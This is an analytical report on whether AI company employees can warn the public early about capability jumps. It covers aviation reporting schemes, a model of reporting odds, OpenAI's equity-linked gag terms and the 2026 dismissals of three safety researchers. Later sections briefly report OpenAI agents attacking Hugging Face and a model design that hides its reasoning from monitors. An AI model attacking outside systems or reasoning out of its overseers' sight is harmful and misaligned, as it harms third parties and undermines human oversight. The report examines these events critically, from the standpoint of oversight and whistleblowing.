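The engineers had given about 15 hours' notice, and NASA could have postponed the launch within minutes. Six months earlier, one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had written to Thiokol's management that a failure of the seals could cost lives. The people who received the warning had enough lead time, in the sense used for AI, but decided not to act.

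Employees at an AI company would recognize the engineers' reasons. The engineers had data from only a couple of dozen flights, and the seals had been damaged on a warm day as well as a cold one. They could not prove that the launch would fail, and they felt that the managers were demanding this proof. An engineer who says that a model has changed in kind would probably face the same demand, with even less past data.

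The warning also didn't get high enough in the organisation. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know Thiokol had first advised against launching. The result might have been different if they had heard the engineers' objection. An anonymous hotline would have added little, since everyone on the call knew who objected and why. The engineers needed a way to directly reach someone who could stop the launch and had less to lose from a delay.

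### A confidential scheme that works at scale

A reporting scheme in US aviation grew out of a warning that reached only one airline's pilots. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United alerted its own pilots, but there was no national system for alerting pilots at other airlines.

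The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports, and in recent years has typically received about 100,000 a year.

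Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all use NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each report, remove identifying details, and send out alerts about hazards. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except when they involve accidents or crimes. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty.

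The ten-day limit may be the most useful feature for early warning, because people who wait longer lose the benefit the scheme offers for reporting. Reporting is also an ordinary act, since a pilot can describe a confusing instruction without first concluding that the airline is corrupt. Analysts can combine many such reports and find a pattern that no single pilot would have seen.

An AI version of NASA's reporting system could copy its neutral recipient and low threshold for reporting, but anonymity would be harder to preserve. Thousands of crews fly similar routes, but a report that an unreleased model now does most of a company's research could apply to only a few companies and come from perhaps a dozen people at each. Pilots also get protection from a penalty they might otherwise face, but an engineer who has done nothing wrong would gain little from that. NASA's statistics also benefit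 from the large number of minor incidents, while there may be only one large capability jump before harm occurs.

### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how team size, fear and delay affect the chance of a warning. None of the inputs below is an estimate for a real company.

Suppose N employees know about a capability jump, and each has a probability p of reporting it in time to someone outside the company who could act. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports is

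1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person's chance of reporting (p) is 2%, the chance of at least one report is 64% in a group of 50 and 10% in a group of five. A group can be fairly likely to produce a warning even when each member is very likely to stay silent, but only if the group is large.

Even 2% may be too high. If employees are the first to reveal 4% of large frauds, and about 20 employees know of each one (the 20 is a guess), the formula gives a p of roughly 0.2%. The earlier illustration, which gave each witness a one in three chance of producing a useful warning, would then be far too optimistic for disclosures outside the company.

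Colleagues do not decide independently, either. Suppose there is an even chance that something, such as a recent dismissal, has frightened the whole staff and cut p to 0.2%. With 50 people, the chance of a report is 64% if the staff are not frightened and about 10% if they are, which averages to 37%. If the recipient acts on half of the cases that reach it, the chance of a warning that leads to action is about 18%.

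| Assumption | 5 people know | 50 people know | 500 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reports with a probability of 2% | 10% | 64% | Almost 100% |
| Each reports with a probability of 0.2% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Even chance of either | 5% | 37% | 82% |
| The same, and the recipient acts on half of cases | 3% | 18% | 41% |

When p is small, the chance of a warning depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p, the expected number of reports. Doubling either the number of people who know or each person's willingness to report would raise the chance from 64% to about 87%. If a company cut the number of people on a project from 50 to five, each of them would have to be about ten times as willing to report to keep the same chance of a warning.

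In the 50-person company, shared fear reduces the chance of a report mostly by lowering the average willingness to speak. If everyone had the average p of 1.1% and decided independently, the chance would be 42%, not much above the 37% with shared fear. The difference grows with the size of the group. With 500 people deciding independently, a report would be almost certain, but with shared fear the chance is 82%, because adding colleagues helps much less if the same event has silenced all of them.

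If the recipient of reports acts in only half of all cases, the chance of action cannot exceed 50%, even with a thousand witnesses. Persuading the recipient to act every time would raise the chance of action from 18% to 37% without changing anything inside the company. The Challenger engineers would have gained more from a recipient that acted than from better protection.

Time could matter more than any of these. Suppose the 2% is each person's chance of reporting within 12 months, spread evenly over the year. If a warning is useful only in the first two months, the chance that at least one of 50 people reports in time falls from 64% to about 15%. The length of the useful period is also the input with the least evidence behind it, because nobody can know it in advance.

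Delay can also make a warning out of date. The median fraud in ACFE's data lasted 12 months, and the slower AI disclosures took longer than that. On the four-month doubling trend, a 12-month delay spans three doublings, an eightfold change, so the recipient would be preparing for a model that the company had replaced long before.

The formula wrongly assumes that everyone is equally likely to speak. One determined person with a 50% chance of reporting adds more to the chance of a report than 30 colleagues at 2% each, and a single account can encourage others to follow. The formula also leaves out warnings to managers, some of which may solve the problem. Because p combines several steps, from noticing the jump to contacting the right person, a low value does not show whether staff need better protection, better information or someone to call.

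The model also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a real jump happens in one year out of ten. Suppose also that each of the 50 employees has a 0.5% chance per year of mistaking ordinary progress for a dangerous jump and reporting it. Across 100 such companies in one year, the ten with real jumps would produce about six true warnings, using the original 2%, and the other 90 would produce about 20 false ones, so fewer than one in four warnings would be real.

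Making it easier to report would probably increase both real warnings and false alarms. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It has staff to sort through tips and a legal definition of what it is looking for. A recipient of warnings about capability jumps may lack the staff, the definition or both. An official who has investigated three false alarms may be slower to act on a fourth report, and the assumption that half of real warnings lead to action would then be too optimistic.

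## Non-disparagement agreements and equity at OpenAI and other developers

Financial interests can make a company's whole staff less willing to speak out. Employees of AI developers often receive much of their pay as equity in a private company, which largely decides when they can sell it. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used this equity to stop former employees from criticising the company.

### What departing staff had to sign

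OpenAI gave employees profit units in a holding company. Employees earned, or "vested", these units over time. Under the holding company's incorporation documents, which Sam Altman signed on 10 April 2023, departing employees lost their vested units unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days. Start-up employees usually assume that they can keep vested equity, like salary.

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed on 17 May 2024 that departing staff had to sign a release promising not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose vested equity that was probably worth millions of dollars. Employees who read the equity terms on joining could have taken the release for a formality, because a general release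 is normally just a promise not to sue.

Five days later, Vox published a second article based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two of the cases it reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One employee asked for another week and was refused. An OpenAI representative told another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing "could impact your equity".

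Most people signed. When one former employee refused and sought legal advice, OpenAI changed the threat. It told him that if he didn't sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, occasional events where a private company lets its staff sell shares to investors. He would still have owned his units, but might have been unable to sell them.

The secrecy term also hid the arrangement from current employees. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, many did not realise that hundreds of former colleagues could not criticise the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. The public therefore learned of it about five years later, a longer delay than in any of the AI disclosures with known dates.

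Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. AIWI puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. Because he didn't sign, the secrecy term did not bind him, and he could say publicly what OpenAI had asked of him. He believed at the time that he had given up the equity, but OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, which should have covered his too.

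Kokotajlo was still not free to say everything he knew, because he had accepted confidentiality terms when he joined. Such terms matter a lot for early warning because they restrict the disclosure of facts, and not just criticism as a non-disparagement agreement does. If the engineer in the test case left OpenAI today, they could call the company reckless, but the fact that an unreleased model does most of the company's research would still be confidential.

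### What OpenAI admitted and what it disputed

OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman went further on 18 May, acknowledging that the exit papers had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He apologised for it and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". His signature was on the leaked incorporation documents, though that does not prove he had read every clause. Kwon's position is harder to explain, because he had signed an exit letter explicitly telling an employee to sign a release in order to keep vested units, yet he told staff that his team had caught the problem only about a month earlier. He did accept blame for how long it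 had lasted.

OpenAI also played down its control over share sales. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. But according to internal documents described in CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024), former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity in at least two tender offers, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI had also excluded former employees who worked for competitors from official offers. Its statement to Vox about the price could still be true for those allowed to sell.

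| Point | OpenAI's account | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Power to cancel vested equity | Admitted; dated from 2019 | Exit letters and incorporation documents |
| Use of that power | Never | The leaked papers contain threats to use it |
| Altman's knowledge of it | None | His signature on the April 2023 documents |
| Limits on selling | Same price for former staff, wherever they worked | Lower limits for former staff; none of those at competitors admitted |
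| Release from the ban on criticism | In May 2024, for everyone without a mutual agreement; in August, for everyone | Few public confirmations |

OpenAI's claim that it never cancelled any equity may well be true, but a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out. Someone deciding whether to criticise the company could not know that it would let them keep their equity.

OpenAI's release of former staff from these agreements is the hardest part to check. In May, the company said it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and freeing former employees from existing promises, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people may be more likely to negotiate such a mutual promise, so the exception could have covered some of the best-informed former employees. By August, OpenAI's public statements no longer mentioned the exception.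 Press Herald (2024), which carries a Washington Post report, quotes a spokesperson saying the company had "voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees" in May.

AIWI cites a LessWrong post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, that counted more than 500 former employees bound by the agreements and only five who had publicly confirmed their release. The rest were not necessarily still bound, since many may have had nothing critical to say or not wanted to discuss their contracts with strangers. The post borrows an idea from internet companies that used to state publicly that they had never received a secret government demand for customer data. A company that received one could delete the statement without breaking the law. Former employees who are free to speak could likewise say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative, but only if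 most of those who are free take part.

### The complaint to the SEC

The contracts also raised the question of whether OpenAI had violated the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The rule, which the National Law Review quotes, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such communication, even if the company never carries out the threat. The rule was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*.

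In June 2024, whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements. Their lawyers followed it on 1 July with a seven-page letter to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, on behalf of "one or more" anonymous clients, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports. They made four main allegations:

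- The non-disparagement terms had no exception for reports of securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed OpenAI's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Staff had to give up any reward the government might owe them as whistleblowers.

The consent requirement would have damaged early warning the most. An engineer who wanted to tell a federal agency about a dangerous model would first have had to tell OpenAI, which could then have refused or delayed consent.

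Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, said the agreements threatened staff with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. In The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), one of his clients said the contracts sent a message that "we don't want … employees talking to federal regulators".

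The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report. They argued that the SEC should act even if OpenAI had already fixed its contracts, because the SEC had done so before. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact people who had signed the old version. The SEC has also penalised the games company Activision Blizzard over agreements that it thought could discourage reports, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*.

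OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. In August it specified that the policy covered reports to any national, federal, state or local government agency. This directly answered the complaint about consent but did not address the alleged waiver of rewards.

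Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Washington Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. An SEC spokesperson told Law360 that the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has rejected a complaint or is quietly pursuing it.

The staff of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican and longtime critic of contracts that silence whistleblowers, asked OpenAI for records twice in July. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) requested the revised agreements and details of any SEC investigations. He also asked how many times since 2023 employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them.

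The last question was clever because a company that required consent should have a record of the requests. But a low number could mean either that employees had nothing to report or that the requirement had discouraged them from asking. Grassley set a deadline of 15 August. When the letter became public, OpenAI had not yet given his staff the employment agreements they had requested in July.

Five other senators, led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, had written to Altman in July. Their letter, which Schatz's office published, asked OpenAI to drop permanent non-disparagement agreements and any other terms it could use to punish public critics, such as the power to stop them from selling equity. OpenAI pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). On share sales, it repeated only that it had never cancelled vested equity, which did not address the senators'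 request.

Even if the complaint succeeded completely, Rule 21F-17 would be of limited use to the engineer in the test case, because it protects only communication with the SEC about violations of securities law. An employee could tell the SEC that OpenAI had lied to investors about what a model could do, but the test case involves no such lie.

### Other developers and later terms

Anthropic also used non-disparagement agreements. After the Vox articles, critics claimed that it had asked at least some employees to sign them and keep them secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied in July 2024 that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

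A non-disparagement agreement tied to severance pay is less coercive than one tied to vested equity, because a departing employee who refuses to sign loses only an extra payment and keeps what they have already earned. The effect on the public can be much the same, since in both cases a well-informed person agrees not to criticise the company and may not be able to disclose the agreement.

Larger technology companies have had similar disputes. Google employees won a $27 million settlement in December 2023 over claims that the company's confidentiality agreements blocked whistleblowing. Their lawyer, Chris Baker, thinks employers have learned that a leak can cost them far more than a lawsuit, so they accept the legal risk. Meta has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement.

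OpenAI changed its rules on share sales in June 2024 to give current and former employees the same sales limit and to stop excluding people who had joined competitors. It also promised not to use a clause that let it buy back equity at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Current staff would still take priority over former staff if employees wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

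Fortune (2024) reported in December that the looser rules applied to that month's tender offer. It noted that even Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, and Anthropic's other founders might be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned. If so, OpenAI had given up at least one way of punishing people who left, which was to stop them from selling their shares.

California's SB 53 now also limits what frontier developers can write into employment contracts. But neither OpenAI's promises nor the new law lets former employees sell shares in a private company whenever they want. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the case of Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. He had about $700,000 in vested equity that he could not sell until after the company's stock market listing and a further waiting period, called a lockup.

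### How equity deters without a gag clause

Employees can have strong financial reasons to stay silent even if no contract forbids them to speak. Equity usually vests in stages over several years, and anyone who resigns or loses their job forfeits the part that has not vested. An employer can therefore cause this loss without a special clause, by dismissing the person or making the job unpleasant enough that they leave.

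Vested equity can also deter people from speaking out if the company controls when they can sell it. According to CNBC (2024), OpenAI had held only three tender rounds by June 2024: one in mid-2021, one in spring 2023 and one from late 2023 to March 2024. An employee who missed the first had to wait nearly two years for another chance. Former staff usually sold months after current staff. A company that controls sales can hurt a critic by excluding them from one, or just by leaving them unsure whether they will be included.

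Rising valuations make both kinds of equity more costly to lose. Suppose an OpenAI engineer receives units worth $2 million in February 2024, when a share sale valued the company at $86 billion, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). The units vest evenly over four years. In August 2025, 18 months later, employees were planning to sell about $6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion, according to Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*. If the engineer's units rose in line with the company's value, they would now be worth

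$2 million × (500 / 86) ≈ $11.6 million

By then 18 of the 48 months have passed, so 37.5% of the units, worth about $4.4 million, have vested. If the engineer speaks out and loses the job, the unvested 62.5%, worth about $7.3 million, is lost. Even if the engineer puts the chance of dismissal at only one in five, the expected loss is nearly $1.5 million.

The example probably overstates the gain, because a company's value also rises when it sells new shares to investors, and that does not make each existing unit worth more. If the price per unit had only quadrupled, the unvested part would be worth $5 million. The example also leaves out taxes and any later grants.

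In either version, the engineer has a reason to delay. At the higher price, about $240,000 in equity vests every month. Waiting four months, the time it takes task length to double on the recent trend, would bring in nearly $1 million. Even an engineer who intends to speak could decide to wait for the next vesting date or tender offer, and each month of waiting reduces the lead time. This delay may be the most serious effect of equity on early warning, and a ban on non-disparagement agreements would not prevent it.

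The same arithmetic shows why staff worried about OpenAI's power to buy back units at fair market value. A holder forced to sell $2 million of vested units in February 2024 would have received a fair price that day but missed about $9.6 million of later growth, again assuming the units tracked the company's value.

However, news that a developer had a much more capable model might raise the value of its employees' shares, at least if investors expected the company to sell the model. Shareholders would lose money if people learned that the model was unsafe or that regulators might stop the company from using it. Staff therefore have less financial reason to hide a capability jump than to hide the danger it creates, although a company could still punish someone for leaking good news.

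### People who spoke anyway

Some people have risked a lot of money to speak. The clearest example is Kokotajlo, who refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. But hundreds of his former colleagues had signed, and Vox found that most of those who objected to the terms gave in under pressure.

Ho also spoke against his own financial interest. His remaining equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth, but the day after announcing that he had left, he advised former colleagues to sell shares when they could, because he thought the leading AI companies were overvalued. His case is weaker evidence about whistleblowing, because he gave an opinion about share prices and disclosed no danger. He doubted that AI would soon be able to improve itself, because he thought models lacked the judgement to choose good experiments. He also planned to sell training data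 to these companies, which would give him another reason not to reveal their secrets.

Most of the former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter gave their names, while all of the current employees who signed did so anonymously. This fits the idea that people speak more openly when they have less to lose. Unvested equity could explain part of the difference, but so could wanting to keep the job or stay on good terms with colleagues. There were too few signatories to separate these reasons.

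Employees who have already made large gains may also be able to afford to speak out. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Gain Substantial Wealth Through Recent Tender Offer*, reports that about 75 OpenAI employees each sold $30 million of shares in October 2025. The article gives a company valuation far below the one Clark reported, so its other figures need some caution too. Still, people with even a fraction of that sum could live without another salary.

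Suppose one of those sellers also had $7.3 million in unvested equity. Losing it through dismissal would reduce their wealth by about a fifth. The engineer in the worked example, who has sold nothing and has no other savings, would lose more than 60% of their wealth and could not yet spend the rest.

Wealth does not guarantee independence. People who have stayed long enough to earn $30 million may believe in the company, or may have helped make the decisions that a whistleblower would expose. A recent hire may be more willing to question those decisions but have far less money to fall back on. A restricted project with only a dozen staff may have nobody who is both willing to speak out and able to afford it.

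## Dismissals and leak investigations

Employees deciding whether to speak out have to judge how likely the company is to dismiss them for it. OpenAI's staff got new evidence about that risk on 1 October 2026, when the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after looking for the source of a leak about the design of Astra, its newest model. OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs, which included talking to outside safety researchers.

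### What the leak was about

The dispute grew out of a disagreement over whether people will still be able to read AI models' reasoning. The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in late 2024 work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's researchers later read this text to find out why the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should keep this reasoning readable. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

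Models may not keep writing down their reasoning. A developer can design a model to write down fewer steps and do more of its work in internal calculations, which people cannot read directly. The model might solve harder problems, but its developer would have more trouble noticing if it was planning something dangerous.

Staff at several AI companies were discussing such designs in the summer of 2026. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid them. According to the Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to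 Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing the text.

On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* calls the technique "opaque recurrence". In general, a recurrent model feeds its internal results back into itself, so it can keep reasoning without producing text.

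Pachocki called the report "confused", but he shared the worry behind it and said he wanted to prevent an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch (2026) and two other supporters of AI whistleblowers, OpenAI released Astra two days later, and its own white paper describes the model as harder to monitor. The leak therefore gave the public about two days' notice of the release, which is very little time for a regulator to act. Even so, it may have come much sooner after OpenAI chose the design than most staff disclosures do.

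### The investigation

Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and some other employees, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set those messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

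OpenAI had reasons unrelated to safety research to take leaks seriously. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that police had arrested a Saudi national a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at the company. Astra's design was also a secret that rivals would pay a lot to learn.

But Korbak had a work reason to talk to Greenblatt. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had made Korbak the technical contact for that investigation. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's own chat system as well as on Signal. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information, and METR has since hired him.

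OpenAI gave each researcher a different explanation.

| Researcher | What OpenAI said at the dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply | What OpenAI has said since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He breached trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason |
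| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared company secrets and had permission to speak to Greenblatt | The violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not the problem |

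OpenAI's explanation to Wang is the hardest to follow. If the company did not object to her having access to the inbox, it must have objected to something she did with that access, but it has not said what. She says she did not share the contents of the sensitive email with anyone.

In its general statements, OpenAI has not described the information involved, named who received it, or accused the three researchers of being the source for the Astra article. On the day of the dismissals, the company said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams. It later told NPR that they had violated policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and it has also spoken of a "pattern of misconduct". The researchers say that they never received a written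 explanation.

OpenAI may have an innocent reason for this silence, since it might not be able to describe a leaked design without confirming it, and employers seldom discuss dismissals in detail. The missing messages don't help either side, because they could just as easily have cleared the researchers as incriminated them. Outsiders have no good way to know whether any secret left the company through these three people.

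### The open letter

On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied being the source of the Astra story and said they had worked "within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They said their contact with outsiders took place in discussion with board members and top executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere.

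The company responded the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI also released an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." That agreement doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed the employees, because a company that shares its employees' views on safety could still dismiss them for breaking a rule or to get rid of people who keep pressing those views.

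Balesni and Korbak gave their first interview later in October. Roose and Newton (2026), in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, report the two researchers' claim that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Balesni has been less certain elsewhere, writing that part of him hoped the cause was a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". This third explanation deserves more attention, because a security team under pressure could have mistaken authorised contact for a leak without anyone intending to punish criticism.

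### The response in Congress

On the day of the dismissals, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers." On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Sam Altman 11 sets of questions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted it to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

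The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply, and the three researchers do not seem to have sued. Casar's group could not force an answer because Democrats were in the minority. On 3 January 2027, Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). A committee could then demand the file from OpenAI's leak investigation, probably the only evidence that could show which account is right.

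The same letter contains what may be the best example so far of an early warning by AI company staff. Citing the New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the release on schedule. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

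If this is accurate, the employees had noticed the weakness, understood it and told people who could fix it, with months to spare. It failed at the last of the five steps that a warning has to pass, because the recipients did not act. OpenAI said in late October that its new monitoring system, run on the records of the attack, flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. Thirty hours is enough to stop a test, but the employees had offered the company far more time than that. (The system also had the advantage of a test that its builders designed after they knew what had happened.)

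### When the warning is the secret

The October case bears directly on capability jumps because the secret was a design change that made a new model more capable. Most earlier disclosures by AI company staff were about conduct, such as a skipped review or a shortened test, which an employee can describe without helping a competitor much. An employee warning officials about Astra would have had to say something like "our new model reasons more and writes less of it down", and a rival who heard that would learn that the approach works.

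Knowing that an approach works is valuable even without the technical details. Researchers at another company may have considered the same idea and dropped it because they doubted it would work. They might return to it if they heard that Astra had succeeded, which would make the race that Pachocki feared more likely. OpenAI's concerns about secrecy and safety could therefore both be reasons against disclosure in this case.

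Balesni's proposal shows how an employee can raise a concern without revealing company secrets. He could argue to outsiders that companies should not build models with hidden reasoning, and he would not have to say whether OpenAI was building one. But an official cannot learn from a general argument that the danger has arrived, or at which company.

The engineer in the test case would have the same difficulty, because "an unreleased model now does most of our research" is both a warning and commercial news, even without any technical detail.

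Balesni, Korbak and Wang all say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. If so, their whistleblowing consisted of warning people inside the company about dangerous designs, and the public got no warning from them until after they had lost their jobs. By then they could describe the kind of design that worried them, but they gave no details of any particular model.

### Why motive is hard to prove

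Retaliation is harder to recognise when the employee has broken a rule. People who work on sensitive projects have many rules to follow, and an investigator who searches someone's phone and emails will often find that they have broken one. The company can then cite that violation to justify a dismissal it would not have carried out if the employee had kept quiet.

Suppose a company dismisses 30 of every 100 employees who break a confidentiality rule, but 60 of every 100 who break it and have also criticised the company's safety practices. Thirty of those 60 would have kept their jobs if they had not been critics. Yet the company could show a real breach in all 60 cases, and nobody could tell which 30 people it had punished for speaking.

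To judge whether a dismissal was retaliation, an outsider would need to know how the company treats people who break the same rule but have never criticised it. OpenAI's security team interviewed other employees during the Astra investigation. The case for retaliation would be stronger if some of them also used Signal for work and kept their jobs, and weaker if OpenAI dismissed people who had never raised concerns. OpenAI has not made this information public.

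OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The company said he had leaked information in a brainstorming document, which he had shared with three outside researchers. He replied that the document was harmless and that sharing drafts this way was normal. He has said that when he asked which part was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. If he is right, OpenAI treated as secret its own estimate of when a very large capability jump might come.

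Aschenbrenner also says that OpenAI's human resources department had already given him an official warning for sending the board his memo on weak security, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. In interviews before his dismissal, the company asked about his views on safety, his team's loyalty and what he had done during the board's dispute with Altman in 2023. He says that someone then told him the security memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning".

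That remark would be unusually direct evidence of motive, but it comes only from Aschenbrenner. Mowshowitz, who is very critical of OpenAI here, had seen no denial when he wrote about it in June 2024. The next month, an OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his departure. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he shared the document, but differ on whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for that alone. OpenAI acted about six months after he shared it, which gives his version some support.

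In a case that did not involve a leak, OpenAI dismissed a senior product-policy executive in January 2026 who had opposed the planned launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal reported the following month. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denied, and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Her objection concerned a planned consumer feature, so the case has little to do with capability jumps. But her colleagues would have had the same trouble working out what had happened, because they knew about her objection but could not examine the allegation against her.

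### What colleagues learn

If staff know that a colleague was dismissed for sending a secret file to a competitor, they can avoid doing the same and go on raising concerns. But when the reason is vague, they can't tell which part of the colleague's behaviour led to the dismissal, so the safest response is to avoid all of it, including the parts that the company says it welcomes.

Korbak says that former colleagues tell him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or speak to third parties. He wants developers to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Wang worried that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". She and Korbak are describing other people's feelings during a dispute of their own, so their accounts are weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. Even a few frightened employees could matter, though, if they work with the newest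 models.

OpenAI's new arrangements for outside evaluators give them little protection. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will assess its safety work from inside the company. Altman had promised in September to match the employee-level access that Anthropic gives METR. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of this promise, and the former OpenAI researchers have called the terms unacceptable.

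The rules on conversations matter most for early warning. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo's assessors. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to an NPR report carried by HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An engineer who was not on the list would therefore have to become known to the company before explaining an urgent concern.

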